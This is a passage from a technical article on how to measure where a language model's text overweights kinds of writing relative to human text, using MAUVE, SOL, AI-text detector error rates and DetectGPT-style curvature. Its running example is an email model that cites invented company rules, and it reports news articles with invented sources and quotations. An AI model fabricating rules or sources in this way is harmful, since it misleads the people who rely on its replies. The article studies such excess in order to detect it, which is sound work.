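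Counting texts instead of uses solves this problem, but the ratio for a set of texts is still an average, and parts of the set can differ greatly from it. Suppose "additionally" appears in 2% of people's emails and 20% of a model's, a ratio of 10. Suppose also that 0.5% of people's emails contain both "additionally" and a personal aside, but only 0.05% of the model's do. The model underweights these emails by a factor of 10, even though they contain a word it overuses. Among the peer reviews, "potential" is a sign of model text, but it appeared in 15,012 reviews by people, compared with 92,929 by GPT-4o.

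Multiplying the ratios of several words does not give the ratio of a text. In the generated stories, "lighthouse" is about 550 times as frequent as in novels and "keeper" about 200 times. Their product is over 100,000, but that would be the right ratio for the pair only if the two words occurred independently in both the stories and the novels. A story with a lighthouse is much more likely to have a keeper, whether a model or a person wrote it, so the product counts much of the excess twice.

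An overweighted text may also contain no overused word. The model in the email example cites an invented company rule 101 times as often as people do. Suppose that every reply citing the rule contains the word "policy", and that 2% of all other replies do too, both from people and from the model. The word then appears in about 2% of human replies and 3% of the model's, a ratio of about 1.5, which is far too low to stand out in a list headed by "additionally".

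## What do MAUVE and other divergence frontiers reveal?

Counting features requires someone to choose them in advance, but MAUVE does not. It groups similar texts into clusters, compares the share of human texts that falls in each cluster with the share of model texts that does, and summarizes the differences as a score between 0 and 1. The score measures only the overall distance between the two sets of texts. The cluster counts, which can't be recovered from the score, also show roughly which kinds of text the model produces more often than people do.

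### Two errors and the curve between them

MAUVE combines the two errors introduced earlier: excess, which KL(Q|P) measures, and omission, which KL(P|Q) measures. Either divergence can be infinite. Pillutla and colleagues avoid infinite values by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Since R always contains a share 1 − λ of Q, the ratio Q/R cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ) for any text, and KL(Q|R) cannot exceed ln[1/(1 − λ)]. By the same reasoning, KL(P|R) cannot exceed ln(1/λ).

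As λ rises from 0 to 1, R changes from Q to P, KL(Q|R) rises from 0 to KL(Q|P), and KL(P|R) falls from KL(P|Q) to 0. These pairs of values form the divergence frontier. It is a frontier because no distribution is closer to both P and Q than R is. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, prove this with an identity. For any distribution S, the weighted sum λKL(P|S) + (1 − λ)KL(Q|S) equals the same sum for R plus KL(R|S), which is never negative.

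MAUVE rescales the frontier to fit inside a square by plotting e^(−5·KL(Q|R)) on one axis and e^(−5·KL(P|R)) on the other. The constant 5 only spreads the scores over a convenient range. The score is the area under the curve. If P and Q are identical, both divergences are zero for every λ and the area is 1. In the email example, the equal mixture (λ = ½) gives KL(Q|R) = 0.0127 and KL(P|R) = 0.0134, and the area under the whole curve is 0.989.

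### From texts to cluster counts

Nobody can compute these divergences for whole texts, so MAUVE works with clusters:

1. **Sample.** Collect, typically, 5,000 human texts and have the model write 5,000 continuations of the same openings.
2. **Embed.** Run each text through a language model, originally GPT-2 Large, and keep the vector that represents its internal state at the last token.
3. **Cluster.** Pool all 10,000 vectors and divide them into, say, 500 groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
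4. **Count.** Find the share of the human texts and the share of the model texts that fall into each cluster.
5. **Compare.** Treat those shares as P and Q, and compute the curve and the area.

The fourth step roughly maps the regions the model overweights. An average cluster holds ten human texts and ten model texts. Among 5,000 replies from the email model, about 50 cite an invented company rule (E), while 5,000 human replies usually contain one such reply or none. If the embedding places these replies close together, they may form a cluster with 50 model texts and no human ones. Someone who sorted the clusters by their ratio of model to human texts and read the top few would then find the invented rules, even without suspecting them beforehand.

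K-means doesn't use the labels "model" and "person", so a researcher can run a permutation test on each cluster. A count of 50 to 0 would arise by chance about once in 10^15 times, so it easily remains significant after correction for 500 tests. The estimated ratio again depends on the smoothing constant. Adding ½ to both counts happens to give the true value of 101, but adding 1 gives 51.

In their 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues also tried a finer method, which estimates the ratio of model to human probability separately for each model text. They found the text's nearest neighbours in the pooled sample and divided the number of model texts among them by the number of human texts. The number of neighbours limits the range of these estimates, so with 20 neighbours, the estimate is at most 19 if any neighbour is human-written, and infinite otherwise.

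### The original validation

The evidence that MAUVE tracks quality comes from 2021 tests on GPT-2 and Grover, two model families from 2019. Pillutla and colleagues checked whether the score reproduced known differences. On web text, the largest GPT-2 scored 0.94 with top-p truncation, 0.88 with ordinary sampling, and 0.02 when it always chose the most probable token, which makes it repeat itself. With truncation, the score rose with model size, from 0.878 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.940 for the largest, and fell as the generated texts grew longer.

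They also built a deliberately bad generator that matched the perplexity of human text. It chose the first 15% of each text's tokens at random, then picked tokens that brought the running perplexity to the human level. A common measure that compares only perplexities rated it almost perfect, while MAUVE gave it 0.06.

To provide a human comparison, 214 crowdworkers judged pairs of continuations drawn from human writing and from eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the workers' ranking of how human-like the texts were, 0.86 with how sensible, and 0.81 with how interesting. The best other measure reached 0.83 for human-likeness. This is good evidence that MAUVE can rank eight weak systems by overall quality, but it doesn't show that MAUVE detects a rare fault in a strong one.

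### Precision and recall for text

The area does not show which of the two errors a model makes. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) demonstrated this with news articles. The reference collection was half world news and half sport. One imitation contained only world news, so it lacked sport. Another was split evenly between world news, sport, business and technology, so half of its articles were off topic. MAUVE gave the two imitations almost the same score.

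We would expect this mathematically if topic is the only difference. With the equal mixture, the imitation that lacks sport has KL(Q|R) = 0.288 and KL(P|R) = 0.144. For the imitation with extra topics, the two values are swapped. The same happens all along the frontier, so the two curves are mirror images with the same area.

The swap also shows that the two divergences match their labels only loosely in the middle of the curve. There, KL(Q|R) is lower for the imitation that writes off-topic articles, even though it is supposed to measure excess. It becomes much larger for that imitation only towards the end of the curve, where R is almost equal to P.

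Le Bronnec and colleagues therefore report two separate measures, adapted from image generation. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall within the range of human text, and recall is the share of human texts that fall within the range of the model's. To estimate the human range, they embed 4,000 human texts and draw a ball around each one that just reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour. A model text counts towards precision if it lies in at least one ball. They calculate recall in the same way, using balls around the model's texts.

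They applied this to Llama 2, Mistral and other open models of that generation, which continued short openings from web pages. The post-trained models had higher precision and lower recall than their pretrained versions, meaning that they strayed less often from what people write but covered less of it. Larger models had higher recall. When the task was to write biographies in the style of Wikipedia, adding example biographies to the prompt restored much of the post-trained models' recall.

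Low precision is a sign of excess, and the model texts outside every ball show where the excess lies. But precision measures only whether people write such text at all, so excess within the human range doesn't affect it. A model that accepted every request to move a meeting would have perfect precision. For invented company rules, precision depends on which human replies are sampled. Two thirds of samples of 4,000 human replies contain no invented rules, and precision would then be about 0.99, provided that the embedding keeps the invented rules apart from everything else. If the sample contains exactly one reply with an invented rule, its fourth-nearest neighbour is some other kind of reply. Its ball is therefore very wide and probably covers all the model's invented rules, which raises precision to 1. Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may be sensitive to such outliers.

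### Why a large ratio hardly changes the score

Suppose a region has probability q under the model and a ratio of r, so that its probability among people is q/r. With the equal mixture, it contributes

q ln[q / (½q + ½q/r)] = q ln[2r / (r + 1)]

to KL(Q|R). However large r becomes, 2r/(r + 1) stays below 2, so the contribution never exceeds q ln 2, or 0.69 times the region's probability under the model. A ratio of 10 already gives 86% of that maximum. Invented company rules contribute 0.0069 at their actual ratio of 101, and would contribute 0.0070 if people never cited one.

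The limit is higher where R is closer to P. At λ = 0.99, invented rules contribute 0.040 at a ratio of 101 and would contribute 0.047 at an infinite ratio. But KL(P|R) is almost zero there, so this end of the curve runs along the top edge of the square, and a higher ratio stretches it along that edge with almost no change in area. In the earlier variant with a ratio of about 100 billion, MAUVE would be less than 0.001 lower.

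Other summaries of the frontier have the same limitation. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) proposes the frontier integral, which averages λKL(P|R) + (1 − λ)KL(Q|R) over all λ and doubles the result, so that it runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives a region more probability than people do, that region contributes at most half its probability under the model. Invented rules contribute 0.0046 of the total of 0.0178, and could contribute at most 0.0051.

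That is still 26% of the total, compared with 0.6% of MMD² with an exact-match kernel. A divergence frontier therefore gives substantial weight to text that the model rarely produces and people almost never do. The weight depends on how often the model produces the text and hardly at all on how much rarer it is among people.

MAUVE also does better than perplexity on the two email models compared earlier. It scores the model that invents company rules slightly lower than the one that doesn't (0.989 against 0.991). But this gap is half the gap between the two largest GPT-2 models (0.936 and 0.940), and the scores alone wouldn't show a user that one model has a ratio of 101.

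All this assumes that invented rules have their own cluster. If k-means groups them with replies that ask for a reason (C), the merged ratio is 0.49, as before. The excess then disappears from the score, and the map shows a shortage instead.

### How many clusters to use

More clusters would separate such replies, but each would contain fewer texts, so its count would be noisier. Merging texts into clusters can only make P and Q look more alike, but small samples tend to make them look more different because each sample misses clusters that the other happens to include.

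Liu and colleagues derive upper limits on both errors for the frontier integral. With n texts from each side and k clusters, the sampling error is at most of order √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. With the best possible division into k clusters, the clustering error is at most of order 1/k. These limits are equal when k³ = n, so the researchers recommend making the number of clusters proportional to the cube root of the sample size. In simulations with two-dimensional data, this rule gave the smallest total error once n reached about 10,000.

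For 5,000 texts, the cube root is about 17, so both limits are about 0.06 if we ignore the constants. Invented rules can contribute at most 0.005 to the integral. To lower both limits to 0.005, we would need 200 clusters and eight million texts from each side. The real errors may be much smaller than these worst-case limits, but the limits don't guarantee that we could detect an excess of this size from the score.

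The limit of 1/k also assumes that texts are grouped by their ratio of P to Q, which nobody can do in practice because those ratios are unknown. The theory does not cover k-means, which groups texts by the similarity of their embeddings. The limits also do not apply at the very ends of the frontier, because no estimator of the ordinary KL divergence has a finite worst-case error.

Most users set the number of clusters, k, far above the cube root of the sample size, usually at a tenth of the sample size. Pillutla and colleagues defend large values of k, arguing that the sampling error grows much more slowly with k when a few clusters hold most of the text. They also recommend adding a small constant to each cluster's count, which helps most when there are nearly as many clusters as texts. A good default is ½, which Juzek also used for word counts.

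### What the clusters leave out

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) argues that MAUVE works for a different reason than its inventors gave. The KL divergence between two distributions of texts equals the divergence between their cluster shares plus the average divergence within clusters. MAUVE measures the first part and ignores the second, so it can only underestimate the difference between the texts.

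The part that the clusters ignore seems to be large. Pimentel and colleagues compared the true probabilities that GPT-2 models gave to their own texts with estimates based on cluster shares, and found a negative correlation for all four model sizes. A simple model based on five-word sequences estimated the probabilities much better. Yet the cluster shares predicted human ratings better than estimates based on the texts themselves, whichever divergence the team used. Two ordinary divergences predicted the ratings slightly better than MAUVE's area. The team concludes that MAUVE succeeds mainly because of the clusters.

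To test which features of text the clusters reflect, they altered 2,500 human web articles and compared them with 2,500 untouched ones. Scrambling the words or removing all common function words produced a large divergence. Swapping first halves between articles produced a smaller one, which suggests that the clusters reflect coherence. But removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. By all the cluster-based measures, the web articles without these words were closer to human text than GPT-2's output was.

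This is an extreme case of an undetected excess. People almost never write a whole web article without "a", "an" or "the", so the total variation distance from ordinary text must be close to 1, and the ratio on the altered texts is very large. Yet the altered texts fall into the same clusters as the originals. Cutting the web articles to a third of their length had a larger effect than removing these words, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that text length affects MAUVE.

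Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may help when ranking good models, which rarely make grammatical mistakes, but it is a serious problem for someone looking for an excess. Clusters built from general web text were also poor at predicting a text's author or topic, though they did predict whether a review was positive or negative. They might therefore barely show that a model overproduced one topic.

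The choice of embedding can hide even more. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers evaluate synthetic text that is meant to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Several popular embedding models read only the first 75 to 256 tokens by default, but the scientific abstracts and clinical notes in the study average about 300 and 450 tokens. With those models, MAUVE would miss any excess that appears only after the cutoff, such as a stock closing paragraph. The paper also reports that weaker embedding models gave the same synthetic dataset a higher score than a stronger one did, and that using fewer clusters raises the score.

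### Stability, position and the SOL distance

The original embedding has the opposite problem with position. It represents each text by the model's state at the last token, which depends mostly on what came shortly before. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) replaced tokens at the beginning of texts with random ones, and MAUVE did not detect the change. Averaging the states at all tokens fixes this, but the score then falls too quickly. Inserting a meaningless marker once every ten words already brought it close to zero, so it could not distinguish moderate from severe damage.

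With the last-token embedding, shuffling a small share of the words barely lowers the score. Two sets of untouched human documents scored 0.970 against each other. Shuffling 5% of the words in every document of one set lowered the score only to 0.953, although people would hardly ever write such documents. The score fell to 0.84 with 10% of the words shuffled and 0.36 with 20%.

Kornhardt and colleagues also found that a single model's score changed with the number of texts and clusters. With the usual one cluster for every ten texts, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts.

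Pillutla and colleagues had tested robustness in the original paper, with more favourable results. Changing the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 left the ranking of GPT-2 systems almost unchanged (correlations of at least 0.99). Replacing k-means with either of two other clustering methods, or GPT-2's embeddings with RoBERTa's, also left the ranking almost unchanged. In the 2023 paper, they found that most embeddings from language models gave useful results, while direct comparison of strings did not.

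The two sets of findings are compatible because the early tests examined the ranking of systems that differed greatly, with scores from 0.02 to 0.94, while Kornhardt and colleagues examined the value of one score. MAUVE scores can therefore rank systems if the same person computes them all with the same settings, but a score means little on its own or next to one from another paper.

SOL, the alternative that Kornhardt and colleagues propose, compares two collections of text without clustering. It represents each text as a cloud of points, one for the language model's state at each token. It projects the clouds onto random directions, reduces each text to a single number, sorts the numbers for each collection and measures how far apart the two sorted lists are. It averages the results over many projections. The average is a Wasserstein distance, which roughly measures how much probability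 has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

On human and autoregressive web text, SOL stabilized with far fewer texts than MAUVE. It is less clear that SOL agrees better with people. On new samples from the eight original GPT-2 systems, its correlation with the human-likeness ranking was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for MAUVE with the same embedding. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight can produce a difference of that size. With Dream, a newer model that reads text in both directions, SOL reached 0.95 and MAUVE 0.88.

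SOL can also be sensitive to position. With GPT-2 Large as the embedding model, shuffling some words at the start of each text raised the distance from 0.224 to 0.340, but the same change at the end raised it only to 0.226. SOL with GPT-2 Large could therefore miss an excess in closing sentences. With Dream, the two changes had about the same effect, which is one reason Kornhardt and colleagues recommend it.

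SOL measures distance but does not locate an excess. In a repeat of the news experiment, the distance grew both when a topic disappeared and when new topics appeared, so SOL does not even distinguish an excess from an omission. It also produces no cluster counts to inspect, and it does not respond to large ratios. Correcting the email model requires moving 0.0100 of probability away from invented rules if people cite them once in 10,000 replies, and 0.0101 if people never do, so the distance is almost the same in both cases.

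## What does the accuracy of AI-text detectors say about excess probability?

An AI-text detector scores one text at a time, whereas MAUVE compares two collections of text. The detector flags a text as AI-written if its score passes a threshold. Teachers and editors use detectors to find out who wrote something, so researchers usually report how often the detectors are wrong. These error rates also measure excess probability, because they show how much probability the model and people each give to the region of texts that the detector flags.

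### From error rates to a ratio

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that a detector flags a text from the model, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a text from a person. If F is the set of all texts that the detector would flag, these rates are the probabilities of F under the two distributions:

TPR = Q(F) and FPR = P(F)

The ratio for F is therefore TPR/FPR, and its excess mass is TPR − FPR. Any detector that flags model text more often than human text has found an overweighted region, however it works internally. No region's excess mass can exceed the total variation distance (TV), so

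TPR − FPR ≤ TV

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, note that a detector reaches this limit if it flags exactly the texts that are at least as probable under the model as among people. Nobody can build that detector for real text, because nobody knows P. A real detector's error rates therefore give only a lower bound on the distance.

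Three simple detectors for the email example show how the ratio and the excess mass differ:

| Replies that the detector flags | TPR | FPR | Ratio | Excess mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances (A) and invented company rules (E) | 0.7101 | 0.6001 | 1.18 | 0.11 |
| Acceptances only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Invented company rules only | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | 101 | 0.01 |

A detector that scores E highest and A second highest can produce either the first row or the last. A strict threshold flags only E, and a more lenient one also flags A. A published pair of error rates describes the region flagged at one threshold.

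Testers estimate both rates from samples, and the estimated ratio is very sensitive to the FPR. If a detector flags none of n human texts, the estimated ratio is infinite, but testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 3/n, which puts the ratio above about n × TPR/3.

### What AUROC implies about total variation

Many papers report the AUROC, a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. The AUROC equals the probability that a random text from the model scores higher than a random text from a person, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a detector that ranks every model text above every human text.

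Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that for every detector

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

This follows from the limit on the error rates. TPR can't exceed FPR + TV or 1, so the ROC curve never rises above a line that starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then runs flat. The area under that line is the right-hand side of the formula.

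The formula also works in reverse. If we know a detector's AUROC, then

TV ≥ 1 − √[2(1 − AUROC)]

An AUROC of 0.7 implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.23, an AUROC of 0.9 implies at least 0.55, and an AUROC of 0.99 implies at least 0.86.

Detectors often score that high on familiar data. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) fine-tuned five small language models to separate people's answers to questions from answers by ChatGPT or Mistral-7B. They paired each human answer with a model answer within 20% of its length, so that the detectors could not rely on length alone. On new answers from the same dataset, every detector had an AUROC of at least 0.994, which implies a distance of at least 0.89.

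All five detectors did worse when Baidya and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other. The drop doesn't show that the second model was closer to people, because a detector trained on that model's answers separated them from human text almost perfectly. A low AUROC may only mean that the detector relies on the wrong features. A detector's AUROC therefore gives a minimum for the total variation distance but no maximum.

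### Does better imitation make detection impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues use their bound to argue that detection will become unreliable. They assume that more advanced models imitate people more closely, which shrinks the total variation distance between model and human text and makes even the best possible detector worse. If the distance is below 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A detector that catches 90% of model texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a distance of at least 0.89.

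The bound is a theorem, but the assumption is an empirical claim with little evidence behind it. One experiment trained small neural networks of different sizes on 20,000 three-token sequences generated from an artificial language, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution. The other compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. It sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and estimated the distance between the resulting sequences. The distance fell as the models grew.

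However, sorting texts into five groups discards most of the information in them, and merging texts this way can only reduce the distance. The true distance could be much larger and might not follow the same trend. GPT-2 has also only been pretrained. Post-training moves Q away from P by design, so a more capable assistant does not necessarily imitate people more closely.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but object to applying it to one short text. Someone who suspects that a program runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. For n independent texts from the same source, the total variation distance rises towards 1 approximately as

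1 − e^(−nI)

where I, the Chernoff information, measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart. In the email example, the distance is 0.11 for one reply, at least 0.75 for a batch of 100, and at least 0.98 for a batch of 300. Detection fails for every batch size only if P and Q are identical.

They calculate that the number of texts required grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples it. That fits small differences in common texts, but detection takes fewer texts when a rare kind of text has an extreme ratio. For example, invented company rules have an excess mass of 0.01, for which 1/TV² would be 10,000. Yet a batch of 300 replies contains at least one invented rule 95% of the time if the model wrote it, and 3% of the time if people did.

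The two papers are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues hold the amount of text fixed and let the model improve, while Chakraborty and colleagues hold the model fixed and add text. More text helps detection in practice. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) tested their detector, DivEye, on texts cut to various lengths, and its AUROC rose from 0.62 at 10 tokens to 0.88 at 256 tokens. This implies a rise in the minimum total variation distance from 0.13 to 0.51.

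Because the ratio grows with length, a high ratio can come from many tiny preferences. If every token in a model's text is only 2% more probable under the model than among people, a text of 400 tokens has a ratio of 1.02^400, or about 2,800. A detector can therefore be almost perfect on long texts even if the model never writes anything that a reader would find strange.

### How accurate detectors are in 2026

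Detection has not become impossible so far. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Some of the detectors were general-purpose language models. Each received one document and a prompt asking who wrote the prose, with no examples, tools or web access. The team compared them with detectors trained for the task, including the commercial Pangram 4.1. (One member of the team works for Pangram Labs.)

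Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each flagged 97% of the texts written entirely by a model. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. The excess mass of each flagged region is therefore about 0.97, and the total variation distance between model and human text is at least that large for this mixture of models and genres.

The ratio is much less certain. Gemini's is about 9,400, but that figure depends on a single human text, and the data are compatible with any ratio above roughly 2,000. Pangram's estimated ratio is infinite, with a lower limit of about 3,100. Desai and colleagues also caution that the errors are too rare to rank the detectors.

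Prompting a general model to detect AI text used to work badly. In Baidya and colleagues' benchmark, published in March 2026, GPT-4o-mini gave the best result from prompting, an AUROC of 0.909. That result reflects the older models they used. Desai and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 55% for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents.

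The language models may have seen some of these public datasets in training, so the team ran the detectors on news articles published after the models' release. Gemini flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram labelled human. If people wrote all of those articles and the detection rate stayed at 97%, the ratio would be about 190 instead of 9,400. But newer models may have written some of the flagged articles, so 0.5% could overstate the false positive rate.

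Human text from before ChatGPT avoids this uncertainty. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025, in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They also had Gemini 3 Flash write a new abstract for each paper from its body text. Comparing abstracts of the same paper largely rules out differences in topic.

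| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Written by the model, 2013–2015 papers | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Written by the model, 2023–2025 papers | 97.3% | 85.1% |

For the older papers, the ratio is at least about 100 for Pangram and 87 for GPTZero, the highest lower bounds that 306 human texts can support. If we treated the newer originals as human writing, the ratios would be only 6.5 and 9.6. Karr and colleagues do not count these flags as confirmed false positives, because the researchers who wrote them may have used AI. If all the flagged originals were AI-written, contamination alone would keep Pangram's apparent ratio below 1/0.149, or 6.7, so we would expect about the measured 6.5 even if the detector had not got worse.

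Detection rates also depend on the prompt. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. A model rewriting a person's draft has a different Q from a model writing from scratch, and these detectors find less excess in it. An accuracy figure therefore measures one Q against one P and does not carry over to another prompt or group of writers.

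### Why text from pretrained models passes as human

Nearly all of these results concern post-trained models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also tested pretrained ones in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*. They took the first sentence from each of 256 passages by people and 256 by AI, from sources such as news, books, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts. Pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B each continued these sentences. The team then ran each continuation, without the opening sentence, through GPTZero and Pangram, which estimate the probability that a person wrote it.

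For Llama-3-8B with openings by people, the average probabilities were:

| Version of the model | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Post-trained | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B and for openings by AI.

These averages limit the possible detection rates. The pretrained model's continuations averaged 98.8% on Pangram, so at most 2.4% of them can have scored below one half. The post-trained model's continuations averaged 17.1%, so at least 66% of them must have scored below one half. If Pangram flags every text that scores below one half, it finds an excess mass of at most 0.024 in the pretrained model.

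One explanation is that pretrained models really do write more like people. Pretraining lowers KL(P|Q), while post-training optimizes for other goals and, as Juzek and Ward found, adds to the overuse of particular words. A detector that responds to these words would correctly find less excess in pretrained output.

The other explanation is that detectors have learned to recognise the style that post-training produces. People mostly encounter AI text from assistants, so a company that trains a detector has good reason to collect that kind of text. Its detector may never learn what distinguishes the output of a model that has only been pretrained from human writing. Xu and colleagues favour this explanation and conclude that current detectors respond more to traces of post-training and to the surrounding text than to any general property of machine writing.

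DivEye provides a test because Basani and Chen trained it on pretrained output. It uses a small language model to measure how surprising each token in a text is. It then computes nine statistics from these values, such as their variance and how abruptly they change from one token to the next, and trains a classifier on the statistics to separate human from model text. Basani and Chen applied DivEye to OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released versions from every stage of training. They collected 600 texts from eight versions, varying the subject and sampling settings, then trained one detector on three quarters of these texts together with human text and tested it on the rest.

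The detector's accuracy was 97.33% on the pretrained version and 100% on versions trained to match raters' preferences or to reason before answering. A detector can therefore learn to recognise pretrained output, which suggests that the commercial detectors passed it as human mainly because they had not learned to recognise it.

The comparison has weaknesses. The two experiments used different models, and the gap between 97.33% and 100% may amount to only a few texts. The sampling settings also varied, so DivEye may have partly been detecting the effects of low temperatures or strict truncation. Like any trained classifier, it could also have relied on differences in how the two sets of text were prepared.

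The two explanations could also both be true. Pretrained output may be closer to human writing than post-trained output is, but still different enough for a suitable detector to recognise. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that part of the difference is that pretrained models produce improbable text too often, while the largest post-trained models favour text to which they assign high probability. A detector trained only on assistant output would detect the second kind of excess and miss the first. Comparing the sizes of the two would require training the same detector separately on each version of a model, sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and reporting TPR − FPR against human continuations of the same openings.

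Until then, if a commercial detector labels a pretrained model's text "human", that is only weak evidence that the model imitates people well. This matters for a quantilizer meant to use human behaviour as its base distribution, since a pretrained model is the natural choice for that distribution.

### How average accuracy hides a rare excess

Even if a detector is trained on the right model, we may learn nothing about the tail from its accuracy. When a detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, its AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. A detector that flags every invented company rule and nothing else has a TPR of 1.01% and an FPR of 0.01%, so its AUROC is 0.505, and its accuracy on equal numbers of human and model replies is 50.5%. Both are close to chance, even though the detector has found the region where the model gives text 101 times as much probability as people do.

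The ROC curve does contain this information. The slope of each segment is the ratio for the texts that receive that score. Texts that cite invented rules form a segment with a slope of 101, but it covers only the first ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis and rises to a height of about 0.01. The AUROC averages the curve's height over the whole axis, so it would still be 0.505 if people never cited invented rules and the segment were vertical.

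A better detector does not solve the problem. Suppose we know P and Q exactly and rank the five kinds of reply by their true ratio, which gives the highest AUROC that any detector of reply kinds can reach. That AUROC is 0.565 for the email model. It is also 0.565 for the second model considered earlier, which does not overproduce invented rules and has no ratio above 1.19, so AUROC does not distinguish the two models.

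High accuracy can be just as uninformative about rare content. Suppose a model writes acceptances, refusals and invented company rules exactly as often as people do, but puts an em dash in every reply. If people never use em dashes in email, a detector can reach an AUROC of 1, and the total variation distance between the two sets of texts is 1. That accuracy would come entirely from the em dashes, which would not matter to someone worried about invented rules.

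Suppose instead that the email model has a recognisable style in all its replies, and that this style multiplies every ratio by 9,700, roughly what Gemini's error rates imply. The ratio for acceptances rises to about 11,000 and the ratio for invented rules to about 980,000. Scores hardly change at such high ratios, so a detector that displays three decimal places would show 1.000 for both.

A detector could also miss the texts where the rare excess occurs. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 miss 3% of fully AI-written texts, and only 1% of the email model's replies contain invented rules. A detector could miss all of those replies and still catch 97% of the model's output.

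Language models that explain their verdicts can provide some of the missing detail. Desai and colleagues asked each model to list the features behind its decision, with quotations. In a separate test, the models had to name the company behind an AI text, and the team collected the features that came up much more often for one company than for the others. Three of the models noted that Gemini's news articles contain invented sources and quotations. An overall accuracy figure would not have revealed this pattern, which resembles the invented company rules.

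Such an explanation points to a feature that models may overproduce, but it doesn't measure the excess. The comparison was between companies' models, so a fault that all of them share would not stand out, and it gives no rate for human writers. The models also received only a topic and a length for each article, while the journalists had real people to quote, so the models may have invented some quotations because they had no sources. To calculate a ratio, a researcher would have to give the model the journalists' notes and count invented quotations in both sets of articles.

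## Does likelihood curvature locate overweighted text?

Some detectors need no examples of human or machine writing. They use only the probabilities that a language model, called the scoring model, gives to a text and to close alternatives. Their scores measure likelihood curvature, which is how much more probable a text is under the model than slight variants of it. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute such a score for a single passage, even when human text is scarce. But the score contains no estimate of P, so a high value is evidence of excess only if we assume something about how people write.

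### Comparing a text with its rewrites

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed that small rewrites of a model's text usually lower its probability under that model, while small rewrites of human text may raise or lower it. Their method has four steps:

1. Hide random two-word spans until 15% of the passage's words are hidden.
2. Have T5, a model trained to fill in blanks, replace them.
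3. Repeat this to get 100 rewrites.
4. Subtract the rewrites' average log probability from that of the original.

If S(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives to text x, and x̃ is a random rewrite of x, the result is

d(x) = ln S(x) − E[ln S(x̃)]

They then divide d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, which improved detection slightly.

If we picture log probability as a landscape over possible texts, a passage with a large d lies near a peak. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates how sharply the landscape curves downwards around the passage, averaged over directions that lead to other natural texts. The rewrites have to be natural because random words would lower the probability of almost any passage. Detection was poor when the team filled the blanks with random tokens.

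DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that also did the scoring. The best earlier method of this kind reached 0.81.

### Comparing each token with its alternatives

Scoring a hundred rewrites is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, instead compare each token with the other tokens that the model might have chosen at that point. The scoring model reads the passage once and gives a probability to every possible token at every position j. From these probabilities one can calculate the average log probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions, μ_j, and its variance, σ_j². The score is

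[ln S(x) − Σ μ_j] / √(Σ σ_j²)

Since −μ_j is the entropy of the model's prediction, the numerator is the text's log probability plus the sum of these entropies.

Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average log probability is −1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.365.

| Probability of the token | Log probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | +0.92 |
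| 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.48 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.59 |

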